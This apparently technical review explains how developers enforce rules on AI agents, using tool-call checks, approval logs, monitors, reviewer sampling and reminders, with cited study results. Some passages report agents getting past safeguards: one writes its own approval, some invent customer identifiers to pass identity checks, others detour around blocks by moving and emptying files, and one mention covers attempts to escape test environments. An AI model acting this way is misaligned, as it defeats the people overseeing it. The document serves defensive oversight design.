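Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with nearly all of the gain, but removing it from a set of five checks lowered success by 2 points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points, and one of those four had never blocked an action wrongly. Differences this small could be due to chance. A correct block can also leave a task unfinished, so if a check lowers task success, that alone isn't enough reason to drop it.

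Extra checks didn't help in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden requests. Building the rule into the tool is often the simplest solution. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) moved rule-checking from the agent into its environment and made several other improvements. Average success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 per cent, but the paper reports only the combined effect, so the contribution of the rule checks is unknown.

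### Checks that read the history

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in the run, such as a rule that the agent may delete a file only after the user approves. A check can enforce such a rule without being switched on and off. In this example, it can run at every deletion and look for the approval in a log.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses rules of this sort in Lean, a programming language that can also verify proofs. A rule can require that something happened earlier, that it happened in the previous relevant event, or that a condition has held since an earlier event. A user's confirmation counts only for the exact action the user saw, and only once. The log sits outside the agent's context, so compaction can't remove anything from it. The agent also can't satisfy the rule by writing its own approval, as one agent did in the inbox experiment.

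In customer-service tasks with five Qwen models, agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without hard checks and none with them. Task success went from 72.7 to 70.9 per cent when refusals came with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The proof doesn't cover turning an ordinary conversation into a record of consent, which a model did in the experiment and sometimes got wrong.

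The same system did much more damage to legitimate work when its permissions were too narrow. In a second benchmark, which tests agents against malicious instructions, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but success on harmless tasks also fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Agents did as well as before on harmless telecom tasks, which rarely require changes. How much a blanket restriction harms legitimate work therefore depends on how often that work needs the forbidden action.

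### Checks switched on by position or event

A check that is impractical to run at every step, such as human approval, is worth restricting to certain points. The reliability of human approval also depends on how far into a session the prompt appears. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

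The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who saw more than 50 prompts may also have been the fastest to click through. Still, these figures are a strong argument against asking people to approve everything.

If each approval costs 50 cents of someone's time and that person catches 13.6 per cent of violations, requiring approval for an ordinary write would lose about 36 cents, even after an error. Requiring it for an irreversible deletion would gain about $5, much less than the $36 gained from the automatic check.

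People seem to check plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of the requests. Users may reject many of those plans over taste rather than danger. But approving a plan takes one prompt, and only then can someone remove an unapproved deletion before the agent starts to act on the plan.

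Later in the run, it is sensible for the program to apply stricter checks to moderately risky actions after a denied command or a second failed attempt at the same obstacle, because it can detect both without judging the agent's reasoning. After compaction, it can keep the stricter checks on until it has confirmed that the rules are back in the context. A low budget is a weaker reason for stricter checks, since there is little evidence that a shortage alone makes agents break rules. None of these triggers helps if the harm comes before the obstacle, as when an agent cancels a flight and then finds no seat on the next one.

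When a rule requires the agent to do something, such as run the tests, the program can check whether the agent has done it when the agent tries to finish. Breaking such a rule involves no forbidden action that the program could intercept. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) refuses the call that ends the task while required steps remain undone, up to a limit on the number of calls.

### Moving the judgement out of the model

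*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea at the end of every stage of a long task. In each stage, the agent sees only that stage's instructions and tools. A separate program then checks for the files the stage should have produced, regardless of what the agent says about its progress. If any are missing, the agent gets a list of them and tries again. If files are still missing after a fixed number of retries, the program stops the run.

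The paper also offers a mathematical argument for the design. If an agent has m written rules and follows rule i with probability qᵢ, the chance that it follows all of them is

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

If an agent follows each of ten rules 95 per cent of the time, and the rules fail independently, as the proof assumes, it would follow all ten in about 60 per cent of runs. Real failures may well cluster, as task errors do. If the same 5 per cent of runs contained every failure, the agent would follow all ten rules in the other 95 per cent.

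In their proof, Huang, Fu and colleagues also assume, without proving it, that an agent's chance of following each written rule never rises as the context grows and eventually approaches zero. Results from experiments on long runs are less consistent. In one of McMillan's coding tasks, compliance dipped and then recovered.

When outside code judges a rule, the formula becomes (1 − δ)ᵐ, where δ is the chance that a single judgement fails. With ten checks that each fail 1 per cent of the time, compliance would be about 90 per cent. If the code never fails, compliance is 100 per cent regardless of context length. This is nearly true by definition, and it leaves out runs where the agent never satisfies the check. The program stops those runs, so no stage passes unverified, but the agent hasn't done the required work.

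The researchers tested StateGate on one task, a security audit with a hidden flaw. StateGate found the flaw, which three other set-ups missed. One of those had extracted 25,232 source files but analysed only 19, while StateGate extracted 178 and analysed them all. The result is encouraging for preventing skipped work, but one task isn't enough to show how well the method generalises, and this task had little to do with prohibitions such as the ban on deleting files unasked.

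### Rules that code cannot express

StateGate allows a rule to move from the prompt into code only if it meets all four conditions. A program must be able to decide whether the agent has followed the rule, following it must leave evidence on disk, the rule must matter beyond a single stage, and the code must preserve the rule's whole meaning if someone deletes the sentence from the prompt.

"Ask when you are unsure" fails the first question. A developer can replace part of it with a cruder rule, such as requiring approval to delete any file that the agent didn't create during the run. This rule is easy to check, but it also stops deletions the user wouldn't have minded, which raises f. The written instruction should stay in the prompt because the cruder rule covers only deletions.

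Translating a policy into code can go wrong even when the rules look precise. Anand and colleagues used a strong model to do the translation and another to write test cases for it, but they warn that the result may still be wrong, especially for ambiguous rules. Checks on tool calls also miss anything the agent says without calling a tool, such as false information about a customer's refund.

### Harmless steps and other routes

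Actions that each pass a check can still do harm together. Suppose the coding agent may not delete project files, but may move them and may empty the temporary folder. It could then delete the old test data by moving it to that folder and emptying it. A check that compares the data before and after would catch this, as would one that tracks where the files came from. Similarly, a running total would catch ten purchases that are each permitted but together exceed the budget.

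In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about checks on single actions. They tested two smaller open models on airline and retail customer service. Their checks stopped up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks without breaking a rule. In many of the tasks completed while breaking a rule, the agent invented a customer identifier, which got it past the identity check. An identity check should therefore compare the identifier with a trusted record of the session instead of accepting whatever the agent supplies.

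The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from this work that a blocked agent will look for another plan instead of failing gracefully, and that checks should consider whole plans. But it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low because nobody has replicated the study. The gains that Reddy and colleagues found are also a reason not to generalise from the study, though agents in both studies often failed to recover from a block.

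A check is worth less when the agent can get around it, even if it never misses the action it was written for. If a blocked agent reaches the same result another way one time in three, the effective c falls from 0.9 to 0.6. In the invented example, the check on ordinary writes would then lose a cent per action instead of gaining two. The check on irreversible deletions would still be worth about $24, but a third of the violations it caught would happen anyway.

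### Wording a refusal

An agent that learns only that its call was not executed often tries the same thing again. Sankar and colleagues compared these bare refusals with ones that named the broken rule and hinted at the missing requirement. With the explanations, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent. The share is still low, although many of the refused actions should never have happened.

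Anand and colleagues give a good example from a travel-booking task. The agent tries to book a train and is refused. The refusal message quotes the rule that the agent must check the distance before any booking, then gives the distance check as the next step. With this kind of guidance, the share of airline tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 34 to 61 per cent. The baseline agent had no checks, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the wording of the refusals and how much from the blocking.

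This kind of hint helps the agent follow the rule. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) argue that a refusal should not suggest another way to finish the task, and should cover the forbidden effect as well as the blocked call. For the lock file, the message might read: "The deletion rule blocked this action. Do not remove, move or empty this file by any method without the user's approval. Ask for approval, or stop and report that the task is waiting." This makes clear that a rule stopped the action, not a technical fault, and gives the agent an honest way to stop without finishing the task.

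### Ending the run

Some agents keep trying after a check refuses them, however the refusal is worded. In one of the airline tasks, the agent repeatedly ran into the same check and failed all five runs. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes checks that allow a set number of retries, then block the call permanently and send a person the full history. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is present.

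Those limits allow for many false alarms. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 refusals by chance. But false blocks cluster, because an agent that needs a wrongly forbidden action will keep requesting it, so a person should review the refusals before concluding that the agent was misbehaving.

The program should end the run after a single attempt at any of the most serious actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The same response suits any action that no approval could make acceptable. The program should also end the run, or pause it for a person, when only a forbidden action could finish the task, because further retries can only be refused again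 or get around the check.

Stopping an agent halfway through a change can also be risky. If it has removed the old version of a database but not yet installed the new one, stopping may do more harm than completing the next permitted step. Before ending such a run, the program should restore the last safe state if it can, and tell the person what the agent has already changed.

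## Deciding where to monitor and where to repeat instructions

When a hard check can't enforce an instruction, developers rely on reminders and on monitors, which read the agent's steps and flag violations. Developers can place both almost anywhere in a run, but reviewers have limited time, and an interruption can spoil a run that was going well.

### Choosing which steps to review

A team that wants to know how often its agent breaks a rule needs to review different steps from a team that wants to catch as many violations as it can.

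The invented agent from earlier had 2,000 opportunities to break a rule in the opening of its runs, 10,000 in the middle and 600 at the end. It broke a rule in 3, 2 and 8 per cent of them, respectively. In this example, the team has time to review 500 of these opportunities.

For the most precise estimate of the overall rate, the team should divide the reviews between the stages in proportion to

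N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of opportunities in a stage and p is its violation rate. The square root measures how much the outcome varies from one opportunity to the next, so a stage gets more reviews if it is large or its outcomes are hard to predict. The three products are about 341, 1,400 and 163, which means about 90 reviews for the opening, 368 for the middle and 43 for the end.

In this example the formula hardly helps. The typical error in the overall rate is 0.68 percentage points with the formula and 0.69 if the team draws 500 opportunities at random.

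Neither sample is good for testing whether the end is worse than the middle. With only 43 reviews at the end, the estimated gap between the two stages is typically off by about 4 points, and the true gap is only 6. Giving each stage about 167 reviews cuts that error to 2.4 points, so a team that wants to compare stages should split its reviews roughly equally.

The team would catch the most violations by putting all 500 reviews at the end, where it can expect to find 40. Drawing the 500 at random from all 12,600 opportunities would find about 12. Reviewing only the end makes sense if every violation does the same harm. If a violation in the middle did five times as much harm as one at the end, the middle would be the better place to look, for the same reason that severity dominates the value formula for hard checks.

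Even then, some reviews must stay random, because the team's only evidence that the end has the highest rate comes from earlier random reviews, and a new model or a new kind of task could change that. Suppose an update raises the rate in the middle from 2 to 10 per cent. That adds 800 violations, and a team that reviews only the end will see none of them. If it had made 100 of its reviews random, about 79 would fall in the middle and find about eight violations, compared with one or two before the update. Before the update, making those 100 reviews random would have lowered the expected number of violations caught from 40 to about 34.

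Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the steps that a monitor did not flag. If they see only flagged steps, they learn how many alerts are false but not how many violations the monitor misses.

A team that mixes targeted and random reviews has to estimate the violation rate for each stage separately, then weight each estimate by that stage's number of opportunities. In the example, if the team simply pooled 400 reviews at the end and 100 at random, it would find violations in about 7 per cent of the steps reviewed, nearly three times the true rate.

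### Whether an alert comes in time

A monitor that works during a run might stop an agent before it deletes a file, which a review afterwards can't do. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured how promptly monitors react when a coding agent starts doing something harmful and outside its task, such as copying secrets or destroying data. Its early intervention rate is the share of runs, out of the harmful runs in which the monitor raised an alert, where the first alert came at the first harmful step or within the next three.

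If the agent first does harm at step 8, an alert at any step from 8 to 11 counts as early. An alert at step 12 is too late, and one at step 5 doesn't count either, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet.

The table shows three of the monitors on 108 harmful runs and 108 clean ones.

| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 23% |
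| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95% | 6% | 89% |
| o4-mini as judge | 88% | 1% | 97% |

The text patterns seem to catch most harmful runs, but they flag most clean ones too. They did no better than alerts at randomly chosen steps, which would be early 24 per cent of the time. On average, the patterns' first alert came five steps before the agent did anything wrong.

A three-step window is too lenient when the harm is irreversible. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file at step 8, an alert at step 9 comes too late. The monitors in this test saw each action before it ran, so only an alert at step 8 itself could have prevented such a deletion. The rate also leaves out harmful runs with no alert. With those included, GPT-4.1-mini reacted early in about 85 per cent of harmful runs.

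Results also varied a lot between test sets. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the GPT-4.1-mini judge had an early intervention rate of 59 per cent and flagged 36 per cent of clean runs. Felicia and colleagues think this happened because the way they built the set made its clean runs unusually hard for the judge. In any case, a developer should expect a monitor to perform differently on their own agent's runs.

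On the larger set, the judge's early intervention rate was 68 per cent when the harm began in the first quarter of the run and 49 per cent when it began in the last, and it was lower in longer runs. False alarms could explain this even if the judge reads late steps just as well, because only the first alert counts and a late violation leaves more harmless steps on which a false alarm can come first. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless steps, independently, will have raised a false alarm before step 85 in 57 per cent of runs. In a long run, the monitor therefore has to keep working after a false alarm, and the program shouldn't end the run at the first alert unless the action is very serious.

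The dataset can show how monitors respond to a late violation, but not where in a run agents are most likely to commit one. Language models wrote the runs, based on patterns from 127 incidents, and were told at which step to place the violation. That step was picked at random, with an equal chance for every step except the first and the last.

### What the monitor should read

The GPT-4.1-mini judge had its highest early intervention rate, 59 per cent, when it was given the current step and the five before it. The rate was 52 per cent with the current step alone and 55 per cent with the whole history. The differences are modest, and no run was longer than 20 steps, but they give some reason not to send a monitor the whole history.

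Some rules depend on events that are far apart in a run. If the user approves a deletion at step 10 and the agent carries it out at step 60, a monitor that reads only the last five steps will miss the approval and raise a false alarm. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested whether models could tell if one event in a list had followed another, with gaps of up to 1,000 steps. Smaller models' accuracy began to drop at a gap of about ten steps and fell nearly to chance. Leading models handled this simple rule but declined similarly on a more complicated one.

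Monitoring worked better when the job was split between a model and an ordinary program. The model labels what happens at each step, for example "the user approved deleting this file" or "the agent deleted this file", and the program checks whether the events happened in the permitted order. In three simulated environments, small models used as labellers matched or beat much larger models that had to judge the whole log. The program can make mistakes only if the labels are wrong or the rule was written incorrectly.

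This fits the finding that even the best judge models usually failed to identify the first mistake in a finished run. It is better to ask a judge model a narrow question about one step than a broad question about a hundred steps.

### When to ask and when to stop

Stopping the agent isn't the only possible response to an alert. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a monitor to choose between letting an action proceed, asking for clarification and stopping it. For every unsafe run in the training data, a model marked three steps:

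- the signal, the first step at which the risk is visible
- the boundary, the step that actually violates the policy
- the last preventable step, after which stopping the agent no longer prevents the harm

Training rewarded the monitor for letting the agent continue before the signal, asking between the signal and the boundary, and stopping the agent at any step from the boundary to the last preventable step.

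These steps can be far apart or the same step. If the coding agent's opening plan includes clearing out the old test data without asking, the signal is at step 1. The agent doesn't reach the boundary until it deletes the files, perhaps at step 20, and a question at any point in between takes little effort. With the lock file, the agent may read the error and propose the deletion in the same step. That leaves no time for an early question, so something has to stop the deletion itself.

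The main difficulty is preventing harm without disrupting safe work. The next table shows how often several monitors failed to step in before harm occurred, and how often they interrupted runs that were safe throughout.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 20.0% |
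| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |

ShieldAgent prevents nearly all the harm, but it also interrupts most of the safe runs. Even the best of these monitors interrupt at least one safe run in nine, so they would be tiresome to work with if each alert paused the agent.

The smaller version of StepSafe first stepped in at the last preventable step, or one action before it, in 59 per cent of unsafe runs, and earlier than that in about 20 per cent. Gu and colleagues treat the earlier interventions as a fault, though some may be the early questions that the training rewarded.

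All of this evidence comes from recorded runs, so nobody saw how an agent would respond to being questioned. Models identified where the three steps occurred, and a second model checked their work. The benchmarks measured unsafe behaviour, including exceeding permissions and acting without consent, which is a broader category than breaking a written instruction.

### The harm from stepping in too early

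Interrupting live agents can make them perform worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict from each step whether an agent would fail its task. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the model rated the failing one as riskier about 94 per cent of the time. When it predicted failure, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

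On 100 factual questions, the agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64 per cent correctly without this help and 35 to 39 per cent with it. The same help lowered GLM-4.7's score by 0 to 4 points and Qwen-3-8B's by 2 to 7.

The change in success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the agent's failure rate without interventions, r is the share of failing tasks that the interventions rescue, and d is the share of successful tasks that they ruin. Interventions help only if p is greater than d / (r + d). An agent that usually succeeds gives them little to rescue and plenty to ruin, however accurate the predictions are.

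In simulated household tasks, where Qwen-3-8B failed about 89 per cent of the time, a pilot on 50 tasks estimated r at 12 per cent and d at 56 per cent. With those values, interventions should help when the failure rate is above 82 per cent, and on the full set of 202 tasks they improved results by up to 2.8 points. Running such a pilot is sensible before letting any monitor interrupt an agent. At that failure rate, however, 50 tasks include only five or six successes that an interruption could ruin, so each task needs several repeats.

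In every ruined task, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps (numbered 0 and 1), but the program interrupted it during those steps. In one task, the agent was asked which "Roseanne" star appears in *Scream 2* and had the answer at once. The program interrupted, the agent began searching, and after more interruptions it reached 18 steps without giving an answer.

This is only weak evidence against reviewing an agent's opening plan in long coding runs. When an agent can answer a question in one step, these interruptions come after its work is done, whereas a coding agent that has just written a plan still has to carry it out. The warning also said only that the action might lead to failure and asked the agent to reconsider, without identifying the problem. A reviewer can tell the agent which rule its plan breaks.

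Avoiding early interventions did not reliably help either. On the factual questions, Qwen-3-8B still scored only 53 per cent when interventions were allowed only after step 5, compared with 57 per cent without any. In the household tasks, the same rule eliminated the gain from intervening. Early interventions hurt the agent on tasks where it usually succeeded, but they also seem to account for the improvement on tasks it usually failed.

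The case for reviewing plans is still strong, because one correction can prevent repeated violations later. But the reviewer should object only to broken rules, not to the agent's approach to the problem. The early steps where coding runs went wrong mostly looked ordinary, so second-guessing the approach is likely to interrupt good runs as well as bad ones.

All of these results concern task success. Nobody has measured how often an early interruption makes an agent break or keep an instruction.

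### Reminders on a timer

The simplest way to reinforce instructions is to repeat them at fixed intervals. Gamage proposes restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. These intervals are each model's "Safe Turn Depth" rounded down, so they are too long for any important rule.

More frequent reminders may not help either, since repeating a coding agent's plan every five steps hardly changed compliance for most models. Models can also usually restate a rule they are breaking, so a reminder that only states the rule may add little.

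A timer also puts most reminders at steps where the agent has no opportunity to break the rule. If it sends a reminder every ten steps, a risky step comes on average four or five steps after the latest one.

### Reminders triggered by events

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a different method.

The 2026 guide covers OpenDev, a coding agent whose program checks for eight conditions and sends a short, specific message when one occurs. These include a failed tool call that the agent doesn't retry, a second attempt at a denied action, five reads in a row, and an attempt to finish with items still on the to-do list.

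OpenDev's builders found that a reminder sent at every step became noise, and that some agents got stuck responding to the reminder itself, so they capped reminders at two for unfinished items and three for error recovery. They also found that agents followed reminders more often when the reminders were sent as user messages instead of as more system messages. These findings come from practical experience, without published figures.

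*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares reminders that appear only after a relevant observation, such as a failing test, with a reminder that is always visible, though it uses small models and measures task success. Both kinds helped on three coding benchmarks. The triggered reminders generally helped more, and using both worked best. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the reminders also differed in content: the always-visible one drew on the results of the final tests.

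Good timing alone is not enough to make a model as small as Qwen3.5-4B follow reminders reliably. The basic model did what a triggered reminder asked only 46 per cent of the time, even though each reminder arrived just when it was needed. After training on examples of following reminders, the figure was 77 per cent.

Alamdari and colleagues ran the closest test on broken rules. Their agents saw all the rules at every step and still broke some. When a program predicted a violation within the next three steps, it either reminded the agent of the rule at risk and told it to double-check, chose the safest of five possible actions, or handed the step to a copy of the model that had been told only to obey the rules. At least one of these interventions reduced violations for every model and environment tested. This supports stepping in when a violation is likely, but it doesn't show that the reminder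 works by itself.

Overall, the evidence favours reminders triggered by events over timed ones. The success of restating rules straight after a summary also supports this. But no study has compared the two using the same reminder and counting broken instructions.

A trigger works only if a program can detect it. If the program can detect the forbidden action, it should usually block the action instead of reminding the agent. Triggered reminders are most useful when the program can detect the situation but not the violation. For example, it can detect that a command has failed twice, but not whether the agent "asked when unsure".

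A rule about particular files has an obvious trigger too. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) proposes attaching each rule to a cue, such as a file path, and showing the rule to the agent when the cue appears. A timer is then needed only for rules with no clear cue, such as one about tone. Even for these, the program could count the times a rule applies instead of counting steps, for example by repeating a rule about functions every few functions.

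### A schedule for one long coding run

The coding agent from earlier has a limit of 100 steps. It writes a plan at step 1, the program compacts the agent's history at step 80, a lock file blocks the database at step 85, and the tests pass at step 97. The user wants the agent to ask before deleting files, to ask when unsure, and to run all the tests before reporting success.

| Point in the run | Checked | Watched | Repeated |
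|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Deletions, against a log of the user's approvals | Approvals and deletions, labelled by a model | Nothing; the rules stay in the system prompt |
| Step 1, the plan | A person approves the plan | Whether the plan breaks a written rule | Only the rule that the plan breaks |
| Steps 2–79, ordinary work | Nothing extra | A random sample, reviewed after the run | Rules tied to a file, when the agent opens it |
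| Step 80, compaction | Whether all the rules are back in the context | The next ten steps | All the user's rules, word for word |
| Step 85, the lock file | Moves, overwrites and scripts, as well as deletions | Every step until the obstacle is gone | The deletion rule, once, with permission to stop and report |
| Step 97, finishing | Whether the full tests ran after the last edit | The final report, against the log of deletions | Unfinished items, at most twice |

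The check on deletions has the firmest basis, because similar checks have blocked forbidden changes in tests.

Whether to have a person approve the plan is mostly a judgement call, because nobody knows how often plans break the rules. If reviewers find almost no violations after a few dozen runs, a model can check the plans against the rules and call in a person only when it finds a conflict.

The developer leaves out timed reminders between steps 2 and 79 because repeating a plan produced weak results, but those results came from older models. Random reviews will show whether this was a mistake. If violations rise steadily through these steps, the developer can try reminders in half the runs and compare them with the other half.

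The evidence for restoring the rules at step 80 is strong. Monitoring the next ten steps is a judgement call, because the experiments don't show how long the extra monitoring should last.

The wider checks at step 85 are based on real incidents rather than on a measured rise in violations after errors. The evidence is stronger for explaining to the agent which rule applies.

At step 97, the program can confirm from the log that the tests ran, so this check doesn't depend on a theory about how agents behave near a limit. The schedule includes no warning that steps are running out, because urgent messages have led some models to break rules. It would also be sensible not to count requests for approval towards the 100 steps, so that asking about the temporary files wouldn't use one up, though this too is untested.

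After a batch of such runs, a team that can do 500 reviews could draw 100 at random from all the opportunities and use the other 400 on steps just after compaction, just after errors and near the end. This split is a starting guess, and once the team has estimated violation rates for each point from the random reviews, it can move the other 400 to wherever they catch the most harm.
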